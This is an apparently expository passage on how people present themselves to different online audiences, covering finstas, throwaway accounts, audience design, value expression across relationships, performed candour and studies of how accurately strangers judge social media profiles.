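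These studies can't show how common second accounts are. Most of the participants whose sex the researchers report were young women, and Huang and Vitak recruited only people who had two accounts. Their participants also had to let a researcher look at both, so students with the most compromising finstas may have stayed away.

Finstas also don't separate audiences quite as Goffman's performers did. Xiao and colleagues interviewed ten users, aged 18 to 26, and all of them said their followers often came from different parts of their lives and might not know one another. One enjoyed watching these followers talk to each other in the comments. This mixing is still context collapse by Vitak's definition. The French Canadian priest separated friends from parishioners because he had a different role with each, whereas finsta users mostly separate people they trust from people they don't. They seem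 not to mind mixing people from different parts of their lives if they trust them.

### Throwaways and friend lists

Unlike the readers of a finsta, the readers of a throwaway usually don't know whose account it is, and this affects what people use each for. Huang and Vitak describe how Reddit users open throwaways for subjects they don't want connected to their main accounts, such as mental health or difficulties as parents. In a 2015 study of throwaways on Reddit, Alex Leavitt found that women were much more likely than men to use them.

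Throwaways are harder to study than finstas because a researcher usually can't find the same person's other account. Huang and Vitak could compare what one student posted in two places. A researcher who found the office worker's anonymous question about overtime couldn't compare it with her public post, "So proud of this team", because he would have no way of knowing that she wrote both.

Friend lists take less effort than a second account, but the writer has to choose a list for every post, and one mistake can send a complaint to everybody. With a finsta, she decides who can see her posts when she accepts followers, although she still has to post from the right account.

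### How much has moved out of public view

The best recent figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta had a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had failed to prove this, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He reasoned in part that people no longer used the apps mainly to see what their friends had posted.

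In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing friends' content. Over the previous two years, that share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Short videos that software recommends from strangers had taken over much of the time.

These percentages measure what people view, and they can fall even if nobody writes less. Suppose a woman spends ten minutes a day on Facebook, all of it on her friends' posts. If she also starts watching twenty minutes of strangers' videos a day, her friends' share of her time drops from 100% to 33%, even though they post as much as before.

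The judge also found that people had become "far less likely to post publicly" and now shared mainly through private messages. He relied largely on testimony from Meta's staff and on the company's internal documents. Meta had an interest in this finding, because its defence was that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people who wanted to watch videos. But its executives had discussed the decline among themselves in 2022, three years before the trial, and an internal Instagram document included a complaint that the app was running out of posts by friends and family to show. The decline is probably real, though the finding doesn't quantify it.

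The judge's reasons fit the research on mixed audiences. People preferred texting a medium-sized group of close friends to sending an update to a thousand acquaintances. Their lists of Facebook friends had also filled up with people they used to know. As friends posted less, the apps showed videos from strangers instead.

People can share more in private without writing more in private. The judge describes people who scroll through recommended videos and send one to a friend. If the office worker sends her sister six videos of dogs, she has shared them without writing anything, and they don't replace anything she would once have posted about her job.

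Some of the text that moved was not public to begin with. The judge calls the old Facebook feed "semi-public", and the users in the study by Bernstein and colleagues shared only with friends. When such users switch to a group chat, they leave a place that strangers already couldn't read. The move to private messages has therefore probably removed less text from the open web than the decline in posting suggests.

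### Is a group chat backstage?

Finstas partly fit Goffman's description of a back region. A student who looks cheerful on her main account contradicts that impression when she posts a crying selfie on her finsta, where her relatives and teachers can't see it.

A finsta's followers are an audience too, and they have expectations. One of Xiao and colleagues' interviewees felt she was supposed to be funny or down to earth on her finsta. Another felt obliged to respond when a friend confided in her. A third said that if he edited a finsta picture at all, it was almost to make it look uglier or more chaotic. Appearing casual could take some effort, much like the obligatory relaxation that Goffman noticed among colleagues.

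The norms of a closed group may change what its members do. *Follow my Finsta* surveyed 296 first-year university students. Having a finsta before university was associated with seeing more posts about alcohol a month into the first year, and with heavier drinking near the end of it, but only for male students. The posts may have encouraged them to drink, or young men who expected to drink may have wanted somewhere to post about it.

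Whether a channel is closed does not determine whether it is backstage. The office worker's company may have a chat that only employees can read, but it is a front region for her because her manager is in it, and she writes there much as she would speak in a meeting. Her family's WhatsApp group is also closed, and there she may play the cheerful daughter. Anyone can read her anonymous question about overtime, yet it belongs to a back region with respect to her job because it contradicts the impression she gives at work. She is still performing for the strangers on the forum, perhaps as a reasonable person whose employer is treating her badly.

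A back region also depends on keeping the audience out. In the studies that Kim and Hiniker drew on, teenagers worried about posts leaking from close friends to wider audiences and were unsure what counted as private. One finsta user told Xiao and colleagues that her followers could circulate screenshots even though her account was private. Another at first accepted followers she barely knew, and stopped posting. She later cut her followers down to close friends.

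Some finsta owners choose to make their private posts public. Xiao and colleagues also analysed ten YouTube videos, with titles like "exposing my finsta", in which owners showed and discussed their posts. The videos averaged 408,000 views. The owners chose what to show, and some showed only a portion of their posts, so viewers saw a new performance made from backstage material. Anyone who plans such a video may start writing finsta posts with YouTube viewers in mind.

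### What web crawlers can read

Web crawlers can read most public forums, blogs under pen names, and posts from throwaway accounts on sites that admit crawlers. They don't normally log in, so they usually can't read private Instagram accounts, posts limited to a friend list, closed Facebook groups, Discord servers or direct messages. Only the participants' devices can decrypt personal WhatsApp messages, so even Meta could not hand over the text of an ordinary chat.

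In Huang and Vitak's sample, 85% of the finstas were private, but so were 53% of the main accounts. Even a public account isn't always open to crawlers. Instagram asks visitors to log in before they can see much of a public profile. In 2024, Reddit began turning away most crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it, while it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. Archives still hold copies that crawlers made before then, so a developer may have many posts from throwaway accounts from 2015 and few from last month.

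Private text occasionally reaches the open web. The District Court's opinion, which anyone can download, quotes an April 2022 email thread in which Meta's executives discussed how stale people's lists of friends had become. The court quoted the thread because it helped to settle a legal argument, and most of what the same people wrote to each other that week does not appear there. Screenshots of group chats also reach the web when somebody finds them funny or damaging. They are a poor sample of what people say in private, and a crawler that collects only text would miss the words inside the images.

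So crawlers can collect some of what people say backstage and miss some of their public faces. They miss the complaints in group chats, but also the polite messages in family groups and the careful ones in office channels. A pretraining corpus could easily contain the office worker's anonymous complaint about overtime and none of the cheerful messages she sends her mother. If it also contained her post about the team, nothing in the corpus would show that the same woman had written both.

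## Audience design: whether readers change the style or also the values expressed

The office worker's anonymous complaint about overtime probably differs from her public post in style as well as content. On the forum she might write that her firm is "taking the mick", a phrase she would avoid in anything her manager reads. Linguists call adapting language to listeners or readers "audience design", and they have studied it for decades. There is much less evidence on whether people also adapt the values they express.

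### Bell's theory of style

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy wrote about audience design in 1982. They wanted to explain how speakers make themselves understood by relying on what they think their listeners already know. The New Zealand sociolinguist Allan Bell, in *Language style as audience design* (1984), extended the idea to style, meaning the way one person's speech varies between occasions. He argued that style is mainly a response to the audience, and he divided the audience into roles:

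| Role | Speaker knows they are there | Speaker accepts them as taking part | Speaker addresses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No |

Suppose the office worker tags a colleague in her post. The colleague is the addressee, and the friends she expects to join in are auditors. Her manager, who she knows might see it, is an overhearer. A man who scrolls back through her account three years later is an eavesdropper. Addressees affect style most, while auditors and overhearers have a smaller but regular effect. Eavesdroppers have no effect, because the speaker doesn't know they are there.

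Bell thought that even topic and setting affect style through their association with an audience. On this view, people talk about their jobs more formally because they link the subject with the kind of person they usually discuss it with.

Speakers sometimes shift their style away from the person they are talking to and towards an absent group they identify with. Bell called this referee design, and he thought it especially common in mass communication. In the 1990s, John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox applied the idea to interviews with an African American teenager known as Foxy Boston. She generally used more features of African American English with black interviewers than with a white one, as audience design predicts, but in one interview with black interviewers she used far fewer. Rickford and McNair-Knox suggested that she was following the norms of her mainstream high school. They may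 well be right, but an explanation like this is easy to find after the fact. If every shift away from the listener counts as referee design, no result could contradict the theory. To test it, a researcher would have to identify the absent group beforehand.

Bell was arguing against the American linguist William Labov, who held that style depends on how much attention people pay to their own speech. The main evidence for Labov's view was an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl. He played noise through earphones so that people could not hear themselves, and had them face either towards or away from the interviewer. For one speaker, Labov had counted how often the "th" in words like "them" came out in the standard way rather than as "dem". Bell added the figures for words like "thing":

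| Condition | Standard "th" in "them" | Standard "th" in "thing" |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, facing the interviewer | 82% | 96% |
| No noise, facing away | 78% | 72% |
| Noise, facing the interviewer | 69% | 86% |
| Noise, facing away | 65% | 77% |

On average, facing away lowered the share of standard forms by about 10 percentage points, and the noise lowered it by about 8. Bell concluded that awareness of the listener mattered more than attention to speech. The difference is small, and it rests on one speaker and on figures for "thing" that Bell had to estimate.

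Bell's New Zealand newsreaders are better evidence. Some of them worked for two stations that shared a studio, and switched between them during the day. National Radio had listeners of higher social status than the other station, which served a local community. The newsreaders consistently changed their pronunciation to suit the station, although they were doing the same job in the same room. They are unlikely to have paid more attention to their speech for one station than for the other. They couldn't see their listeners, so they were adapting to an imagined audience, though they may also have been adapting to what each station's managers expected. In a later textbook chapter, Bell describes a Cardiff travel agent who could see her audience and changed how she pronounced the "t" between vowels according to her clients' social class.

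Audience design can make speakers sound rather passive, as if they merely reacted to their audience. Bell (2016) later argued that a satisfactory theory must combine social structure with people's agency.

### From speech to posts

Writers can adapt to their audience through spelling, vocabulary and sometimes choice of language, though not through accent. In 2014, the linguist Jannis Androutsopoulos applied audience design to multilingual Facebook users facing context collapse. A Greek speaker in Germany can post in a language that nearly all her friends read, or she can post in Greek and exclude some of them without changing her privacy settings.

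Umashanthi Pavalanathan and Jacob Eisenstein tested the theory on Twitter in 2015. They treated tweets that mentioned another user as meant for a narrow audience, and tweets with hashtags as meant for a wide one, because strangers can find them by searching. People used more regional and non-standard words in tweets addressed to an individual than in tweets with hashtags. In a 2015 Georgia Tech press release, Eisenstein said that for many users non-standard English was "not a question of ability", since they could write standard English and saved it for situations that called for it.

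However, hashtags also mark topics. People may write more formally when they use a hashtag because of the topic, such as an election, rather than the audience. *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data* (2017) reports that audience and topic separately affected how often people used Scottish words. Some of the effects differed between the study's two groups of users, so the general finding is more reliable than any particular figure.

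Style can itself express a value, so a researcher who ignores a change in style may miss a change in the values expressed. A tweet in Scots may make the same point as one in standard English, but somebody who keeps her Scots words in front of an English employer may also be showing loyalty to the place she comes from. Referee design, too, is by definition a way of siding with a group.

### Topics and values

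The content of people's writing also changes. Sepahpour-Fard, Quayle and colleagues (2023), in *Using word embeddings to analyse audience effects and individual differences*, followed the same people across parenting forums on Reddit. They compared 956 users of both r/Mommit, a forum for mothers, and the mixed forum r/Parenting, and 480 users of both r/Daddit, a forum for fathers, and r/Parenting. Each user had posted at least five comments on each of their two forums in 2020.

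The researchers inserted a marker for the writer into the middle of every comment. They then trained a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each writer had one list for each of the two forums, and the researchers could measure how close these were to each other, to other writers' lists and to the lists for words such as "sleep" or "food".

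On their own forums, mothers wrote more about food, sleep, potty training and medical care, while fathers announced births and commented on children's looks. On r/Parenting, fathers gave more advice about education, and both groups covered a wider range of topics. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Hogan's lowest-common-denominator effect, since a mixed audience contains more people who might object. But r/Parenting invites questions about children of every age, which may explain the variety. Parents also choose where to post, so a mother who asks about potty training on r/Mommit may have started with the question and then looked for the right readers. In that case, the audience didn't change what she wanted to say. Nor does a change of topic show a change in values, since she presumably cares just as much about feeding her child when she writes about schools.

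*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used private chats to study whether values vary too. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs from apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, each with a different person or group. The researchers split the logs into conversations wherever nobody had written for two hours. A language model then rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or recorded that there was no evidence. The researchers averaged these ratings, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations, to get a value profile for each relationship. They call these values "demonstrated values", which are close to what we have been calling expressed values. They don't treat any profile as the authentic one.

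They first tested whether the ratings differed between relationships. They built profiles from 70% of the conversations and used them to guess which relationship each of a set of held-back conversations came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, where chance would give 23.0%. In odds, this is

$$\frac{0.368 / 0.632}{0.230 / 0.770} \approx 1.95,$$

and a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants put it at 2.00. Twice the odds does not mean twice as many correct guesses, and nearly two thirds of the guesses were wrong. Values do seem to vary between relationships, but most conversations could have come from several of them.

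The second test compared the profiles with participants' own views. Before seeing any results, participants answered up to ten questions on whether they showed more of some value to one person or group than to another. For each additional standard deviation in the difference the system inferred, the odds that a participant agreed more strongly rose by a factor of 1.78. Excluding neutral answers, participants and the system agreed on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones could well be lower.

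Another weakness of these results is that the model read both sides of each conversation. The researchers told it to rate only the participant, but if the other person's messages influenced its ratings, the profiles would differ between relationships even if the participant never changed. The participants' own reports make it unlikely that this explains all the differences. Nobody checked the model's ratings by hand, because that would have meant showing private messages to strangers, and the model sometimes interpreted jokes literally. The participants were also mostly young and university-educated, and some people in the pilot sessions admitted withholding their most sensitive chats.

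Even accurate ratings would not explain why the values varied. One participant scored high on achievement in a group about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), which he attributed to what the group talked about. Another showed more power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. The two groups consisted of similar people, so his role differed more than his audience did. A third said he valued achievement "way more than I expressed in conversations", so people can care a lot about a value and hardly express it in their messages.

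The study also compared relationships only within each person, not between people. Bell noted that one speaker's range of styles is usually narrower than the range between social classes. If the same is true of values, a text written for one audience would still help to tell people apart, even though it gave a slanted picture of each. The chats of 18 people are not enough to establish whether it is true.

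### Choosing what to share

An experiment can change the audience while everything else stays the same. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) asked 1,735 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine a Facebook group about one of their hobbies. The researchers described the group's members as strong Democrats to some participants and as strong Republicans to others. All participants then rated how likely they were to share 24 partisan headlines and two neutral ones with the group.

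People were more willing to share headlines that favoured their own party when the group agreed with them, a modest but clear difference of 0.29 standard deviations. The audience made no detectable difference for headlines that favoured the other party (0.03) or for neutral ones. In a second experiment, 1,637 people answered only yes or no. They were 12 percentage points more likely to say they would share their own side's headlines with allies than with opponents, and the figure for a politically mixed group fell in between.

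In front of opponents, these partisans mostly kept quiet about their own views rather than adopting their opponents', much as the office worker cut "unpaid as usual". If most people respond to an audience this way, their posts are decent evidence of which side they are on but poor evidence of how strongly they feel.

The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They described members who could be "pretty mean" to people with other values and who praised those who agreed, which made the sensible way to behave fairly obvious. Participants also only said what they would share, though Marie and Petersen cite earlier research in which such answers correlated moderately (0.44) with what people actually shared on Twitter.

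They also analysed the Twitter accounts of 1,308 people who had described their followers' politics in a survey. For each standard deviation increase in how like-minded their followers were, people shared 1.47 times as many links to mainstream news sources on their own side. Unlike in the experiments, they also shared fewer links to the other side's sources (a factor of 0.74). For people who thought their followers were overwhelmingly opponents, the researchers' model predicted about 8 links to their own side's sources and 11 to the other side's, a difference well within the margin of error. These people may have been trying to please their followers, but they may also have shared the other side's news to argue with it, and what they shared could have attracted those followers in the first place. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but the Twitter data give reason to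 doubt that silence is people's only response to opponents.

### When writers come to believe what they wrote

Research on the saying-is-believing effect suggests that an audience can change the values a writer holds, as well as how much of them she shows. In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes had people read about a man whose behaviour could seem either persistent or stubborn, and then describe him to somebody who was said to like or dislike him. People described him more favourably to a listener who was said to like him. Later, their own memory and opinion of him had shifted towards what they had written.

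Other researchers have repeated this finding many times, mostly with a single listener. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) tested it with a group. In the study, 57 students in Japan wrote to six other students about a laptop that those six had already praised or criticized. Some participants learned that the six had similar hobbies and common goals, and others that the six had little in common. Writers fitted their message to the group, and later moved towards its opinion, only if the group seemed close-knit and they trusted its judgement. Their memory of the laptop's reviews did not change measurably.

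The study is small, with 51 people left after exclusions, and its result depends on a combination of three factors. Liang and colleagues measured trust at the end of the session, so some students may have trusted the group because they had come to share its opinion. A friend, a mother and a manager are not a close-knit group. If the finding holds up, the context collapse of writing to suit all three might alter the office worker's opinions less than writing every day for a forum whose members agree with one another.

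An opinion of a laptop is also very different from a value. Research on identity shift is somewhat more relevant because it concerns how people see themselves. In 2008, Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock asked students to present themselves as either outgoing or reserved. Some wrote on a blog that they believed others could read, and the rest wrote in a private document. Those who wrote publicly then described themselves more in line with the role they had played. Being outgoing is a trait rather than a value, and the students answered immediately after writing, so the study doesn't show that a post can change someone's values. But it suggests that years of posts plausibly might, as years of serving guests seem to have done for Goffman's hotel keepers.

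This makes it harder to check posts against what their writers privately believe. Suppose a researcher gives the office worker a confidential questionnaire a month after her post, and she says that she is very proud of her team. The post could have been sincere, or she could have written it mainly for her manager and grown prouder because she had said so in public. To tell which, the researcher would have needed to ask her before she wrote it.

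## Performed candour: calculated authenticity and microcelebrity

So far the office worker has mostly kept awkward things out of her public posts, but she could also include one deliberately. Suppose she writes on a professional networking site: "Last month I sent our biggest client the wrong figures. I felt sick. I rang them within the hour, told them it was my fault and stayed till midnight putting it right. Still learning." She admits one mistake and uses the rest of the post to show that she is honest and hard-working. Saying so outright would have sounded conceited. Every sentence may be true, even if she chose carefully which mistake to confess.

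### Treating readers as fans

Microcelebrity is the practice of treating readers as fans and planning one's self-presentation to keep them. In *Microcelebrity and the Branded Self*, Senft recalls coining the term in 2001 while studying "camgirls", young women who broadcast their lives over the internet. She defines it as a commitment to maintaining one's online identity "as if it were a branded good", while expecting others to do the same.

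Marwick (2019), in *The Algorithmic Celebrity*, restates her earlier view that microcelebrity is something a person does, however many people are watching. One of the less-followed Twitter users who answered Marwick and boyd liked to read a mix of one third humour, one third information and one third "genial and unfiltered" material, because "transparency is so chic", and tried to tweet the same mix. The office worker would be practising microcelebrity if she planned her posts like this for 60 followers, but not if she posted once about a mistake and forgot about it.

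Microcelebrity is loosely defined. Marwick now thinks it covers a strategy, a social position and a kind of work, and says that she knows it when she sees it, a test that would not help researchers count microcelebrities. According to Buck's review, Marwick's 2013 book *Status Update* contrasted microcelebrities with self-branders and held that microcelebrities are supposed to reveal private information that feels authentic. Senft's definition, which rests on branding, does not make that contrast. If followers do expect private details, a writer has a reason to supply them even when she does not want to confide in anyone.

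### Calculated authenticity, lying and tact

Calculated authenticity is candour that a person plans for its effect on an audience. The communication scholar Jefferson Pooley discussed it in "The Consuming Self", a chapter of Aronczyk and Powers's *Blowing Up the Brand* (2010). In an interview with Rosenberg (2014), published as *The calculations of authenticity*, he traced it to two ideals he found in the philosopher Charles Taylor's work. The first is that we own our selves and can work on them like a project. The second is that each of us has unique inner depths we ought to discover and express. Self-help writers and advertisers combine the two when they advise people to get ahead by cultivating an authentic persona.

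Rosenberg asked whether people can still be authentic once they know that authenticity benefits them. Pooley answered with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral thought that distinguishes what people intend from what they only foresee. He sees nothing wrong if the office worker wants to be open about her mistake and foresees that some readers will admire her for it, but he thinks she abandons the ideal of authenticity if she confesses in order to be admired. His example of the second case is Dale Carnegie's advice to "become genuinely interested in other people" as a way to make them like you.

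This is a reasonable distinction, but people often have both motives and may not know which one led them to post. One test is whether she would still have posted if she had expected nobody to think better of her. She might be able to answer that, but her readers can't, because she could have written the same words either way.

Calculated authenticity differs from lying, in which a writer states something she believes is false. The office worker's post is a lie if she never sent any wrong figures, but not if she did, even if she wrote about them only to get promoted. Calculated authenticity also differs from tact, in which people leave something out or soften it to spare somebody's feelings, as she would by not mentioning that a colleague should have checked the figures. One post can involve both calculated authenticity and tact, since protecting her colleague also makes her look generous.

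A writer can also plan how careless she seems. The anthropologist Crystal Abidin calls this calibrated amateurism. *#Familygoals* (Abidin, 2017) defines it as the work of contriving an authenticity with "the raw aesthetic of an amateur", whether or not the person is one. In the posts of two groups of family influencers, Abidin found that "anchor" content, such as comedy sketches and covers of songs, displayed their talents and made money, while "filler" content about domestic routines sustained the business. In an earlier post for The Society Pages, she described influencers who put their most flattering selfies on Instagram and deliberately ugly faces and posed outtakes on Snapchat, which gave followers the impression of having entered Goffman's backstage. The office worker would be doing something similar if she left a spelling mistake in her post to make it look hurried. The mistake would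 reveal nothing private, so calibrated amateurism does not require a confession.

### How confession becomes a genre

Performed candour starts with readers, who reward writers for seeming unguarded. Salisbury and Pooley (2017), in *The #nofilter Self*, reviewed earlier studies and found four signs by which people judge authenticity online: consistency, apparent spontaneity, personal details and amateurism. Readers have sensible reasons to look for these. Goffman's crofter's wife could watch how fast a visitor ate, but someone reading a post has to rely on signs in the text, and a writer who appears not to have thought about her audience seems less likely to be manipulating it.

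Writers learn which disclosures bring approval. One of Marwick and boyd's respondents noticed gaining a few followers after tweeting something controversial or interesting. Soraya Darabi, then the social media strategist of *The New York Times*, asked close friends whether she looked too much like a marketer or was tweeting too personally. The owner of Toy Freaks, a children's YouTube channel, was more systematic. Marwick reports that he noticed certain videos got more views, analysed their titles, descriptions and tags, and tried to repeat whatever had made them succeed. He made prank videos, but a writer could study her most popular confessions in the same way. Sites that rank posts by votes probably speed up this learning, because they show successful confessions to more people who might copy them.

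Successful disclosures eventually develop conventions. Banet-Weiser (2021), in *Ruptures in Authenticity and Authentic Ruptures*, traces how predominantly white influencers use vulnerability, burnout, scandal and recovery. Diggit Magazine's *Social Media Celebrity* describes authenticity in "Get Ready with Me" videos as a genre of content. Once a convention exists, people can follow it without calculation. The office worker may have moved from mistake to remorse to lesson because other people on the site do, much as Goffman's performers choose a front from a small stock.

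Marwick's example of a virtual influencer shows that the conventions can be used without anybody's experience behind them. Lil Miquela, a character created by the Los Angeles agency Brud, had 1.1 million followers on Instagram. In April 2018 she posted that she owed them "more honesty". She wrote that she was no longer sure she could call herself a woman of colour, because a company had chosen her identity in order to sell her to brands. An anonymous investor told TechCrunch that people weren't going to believe she was human, so the company made it seem as if she'd had an existential crisis. The post had the personal details and apparent risk of a confession.

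When readers notice the calculation, they look for other signs of sincerity. Salisbury and Pooley found a similar pattern in how social networks advertised themselves. They sampled archived copies of the sites' public pages every six months, starting with Friendster in 2002 and ending in July 2016. Nearly all the services claimed to be authentic, and new ones often implied that older ones were phony. Facebook had presented real names as a mark of authenticity, and its rivals offered spontaneity, anonymity or freedom from advertising instead. The study covers marketing, not what users posted, but companies had little reason to keep changing the claim unless they thought users had stopped believing the old one.

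### Honesty by hashtag

People with few followers also confess in set forms. Papacharissi (2012), in *Without You, I'm Nothing*, examined 1,798 tweets from 15 trending hashtags, which her team collected over six months. She left out celebrities, public relations professionals and others who tweeted for commercial purposes. The median user had 59 followers.

Papacharissi's coders classed 66.4% of the tweets as playful, meaning that they rearranged familiar behaviour in a light-hearted way. Some hashtags were prompts for disclosure. Under #honestlyhour, people wrote that they had never been on a date or that they hated wearing swimsuits and wished they were thinner. Most of the profane and uncivil tweets also appeared under this hashtag and #juststoprightthere. Papacharissi suggests that people sometimes swore or raised risqué subjects to seem utterly frank, and so possibly more authentic.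 The playful setting also protected them, because anyone whose remark was badly received could say it was part of the game.

The 66.4% figure doesn't represent Twitter as a whole, since many trending hashtags start as games. Papacharissi also did not interview the users, and she says interviews would be needed to establish how vulgarity and authenticity are connected. Her examples suggest that not every formulaic confession is a pose. Among the jokes about adolescence under #wheniwas13, one user reported having been gang-raped. A set form can make it easier to say something true and terrible, and a reader who dismissed the whole hashtag as performance would have missed that disclosure.

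### BeReal and the two-minute photograph

The designers of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, tried to make posts hard to plan. Once a day, at a random time, the app notified all users that they had two minutes to take a picture. It used the front and back cameras almost simultaneously, so a picture showed both the user's face and what was in front of them. Users could not add filters or choose an old photograph. Their friends could see how late a post was and how many times the user had retaken it, and nobody could see other people's pictures before posting their own.

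For *Sharing, Not Showing Off* (2024), Kim, Wolfe and colleagues interviewed 29 American users aged 13 to 18, 22 of them girls, in December 2022 and January 2023. Most said they posted casual pictures of ordinary moments. One girl posted photographs she considered too boring even for her finsta. The researchers conclude that the design encouraged authentic self-presentation, and the interviews support this if "authentic" means unedited and mostly unstaged.

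But users also found ways to stage their spontaneity. A 17-year-old girl told the researchers that "nobody can stage something in two minutes", yet she usually waited to post until she was out of bed or doing something. Another participant described people who opened the front door, took a picture outside and went back in. Others retook a picture up to ten times to get the right angle. The retake counter was supposed to discourage this, but it became something new to compete over. One participant's sister had compared somebody's many retakes with her own smaller number during a phone call.

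The app may also have changed what some people did off camera. One girl felt guilty if the notification came while she was still in bed and pleased if it came while she was doing something productive. If she got up earlier as a result, her picture would be accurate, but she would have arranged her morning partly for its viewers.

The researchers interviewed a small group of current users and did not compare their answers with their posts, so the interviews can't show how common staging was. They do show that removing the time to plan is a poor way to learn what people value. Participants complained that a photograph of whatever they happened to be doing revealed little about their emotions, values or political beliefs. A girl may care a great deal about animals, but if she is watching television when the notification arrives, two minutes with a camera give her little chance to show it.

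### What a reader can infer from a confession

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the office worker really values owning up to mistakes. Let *H* mean that she holds this value and *C* that she posts a confession like the one about the figures. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(\text{not } H \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(C \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right gives the strength of the evidence. If people who hold the value are ten times as likely to post a confession as people who don't, the post is strong evidence. As confessions become more popular, both groups post more of them, but the rate rises by a larger factor among people who don't hold the value because it started lower, so a confession becomes weaker evidence. The figures below are invented for a case in which half of all writers hold the value.

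| Situation | Holders who confess | Non-holders who confess | Chance that a confessor holds the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession brings little reward | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Readers reward confession | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Holders find the genre distasteful | 10% | 25% | 29% |

The post is much weaker evidence of the value in the second situation, and evidence against it in the third. The third is more plausible than it looks. Some of Marwick and boyd's respondents strongly disliked the idea of writing for an audience, and one would rather lose followers than do it. People like that might avoid a fashionable confession because they care about honesty.

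Readers can judge a disclosure's candour better by what the writer risks than by how unguarded it sounds. The office worker risks little by admitting to a mistake she has already fixed. If she wrote that the client had left and that she had first blamed a colleague, she could lose her job, and the post would be harder to explain as self-promotion. Even then, a reader would need to know her circumstances, because she would risk much less if she had already resigned or posted from a throwaway account.

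### Whether planning makes a confession false

Some researchers would object to this account because they see authenticity as a standard that a community sets, not as a match between a text and a hidden self. Marwick and boyd point out that fashion bloggers prove themselves authentic by knowing the current trends, while open-source programmers do so by being ignorant of trends. Abidin (2023), in *What I Talk About When I Talk About Authenticity*, likewise introduces studies in which the meaning of authenticity depends on the group and the platform. Salisbury and Pooley add that scholars have been too pleased with themselves for exposing authenticity as a construct. Showing that the ideal has a history doesn't explain why many people sincerely try to live up to it.

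A second reply is that a disclosure can be planned and still be true. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Barry Schlenker's comparison of self-presentation to lecturing. A lecturer who prepares carefully may convey what she believes better than one who rambles. Some of the BeReal users agreed. One said that posting a picture later could be authentic because it showed that the moment had mattered to her.

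The second reply is right, so the fact that the office worker planned her post doesn't show that she doesn't mean it. She may have redrafted it six times because she wanted to be fair to everyone involved. The first reply is right about how people use the word "authentic", but it gives little help in finding out what she values. If her post counts as authentic because it meets the standards of a professional networking site, it shows that she knows those standards, and perhaps that she wants to belong there. Her phone call to the client is better evidence than the post of whether she values owning up, provided she made it before she thought of telling anyone else.

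## Idealized and accurate self-presentation in profiles

Strangers usually judge people from their profiles more accurately than they would by chance, though often not by much. Psychologists have found this by comparing the strangers' judgements with reports from the profile owners and their friends. These comparisons test whether profiles give a flattering and mistaken picture of their owners, as might be expected if people plan even their confessions.

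### Two hypotheses

Back et al. (2010) compared two hypotheses. The idealized virtual-identity hypothesis is that profile owners display ideal characteristics they do not have, so a stranger's impression should match the person the owner would like to be. The extended real-life hypothesis is that people use social networks to express their real personality, as they do in the rest of their social lives, so strangers should see an owner much as her acquaintances do. They gave two reasons to expect accurate impressions. A profile includes things the owner can't easily control, such as messages from friends, and friends would notice if she exaggerated.

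If the office worker is shy but wishes she were outgoing, strangers who read her profile should find her outgoing under the first hypothesis and shy under the second. If she is already outgoing and happy to be so, they should find her outgoing under both. Researchers therefore have to measure the actual self and the ideal self separately.

### How Back et al. tested them

Back et al. studied 236 people aged 17 to 22, of whom 133 used Facebook in the United States and 103 used StudiVZ or SchuelerVZ, two German networks. The researchers saved each profile before mentioning social networks to the participants, so that nobody could edit their profile first.

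The study measured the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to new ideas and experiences. For the Americans, the measure of the actual self combined the profile owner's answers with reports from four friends. For the Germans, it combined two questionnaires the owners filled in about themselves, so only the American half of the study tested whether strangers saw people as their friends did. All the owners also described themselves as they would ideally like to be. Nine American and ten German research assistants then looked at the profiles from their own country and rated each owner's personality.

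People's ideals partly resemble what they are already like, so a judge who saw the actual self correctly would also match the ideal to some extent. Back et al. removed this overlap with a partial correlation. If *J* is the judges' rating, *I* the ideal self and *A* the actual self, the link between judgement and ideal with the actual self held constant is

$$r_{JI \cdot A} = \frac{r_{JI} - r_{AI}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AI}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

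For openness, the three correlations were 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41, which gives about 0.12. The published figure is 0.11, presumably because the researchers used unrounded numbers. The results for all five traits, using the average of the judges' ratings, were as follows (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one):

| Trait | Judgement and actual self | The same, with the ideal held constant | Judgement and ideal self, with the actual self held constant |
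|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

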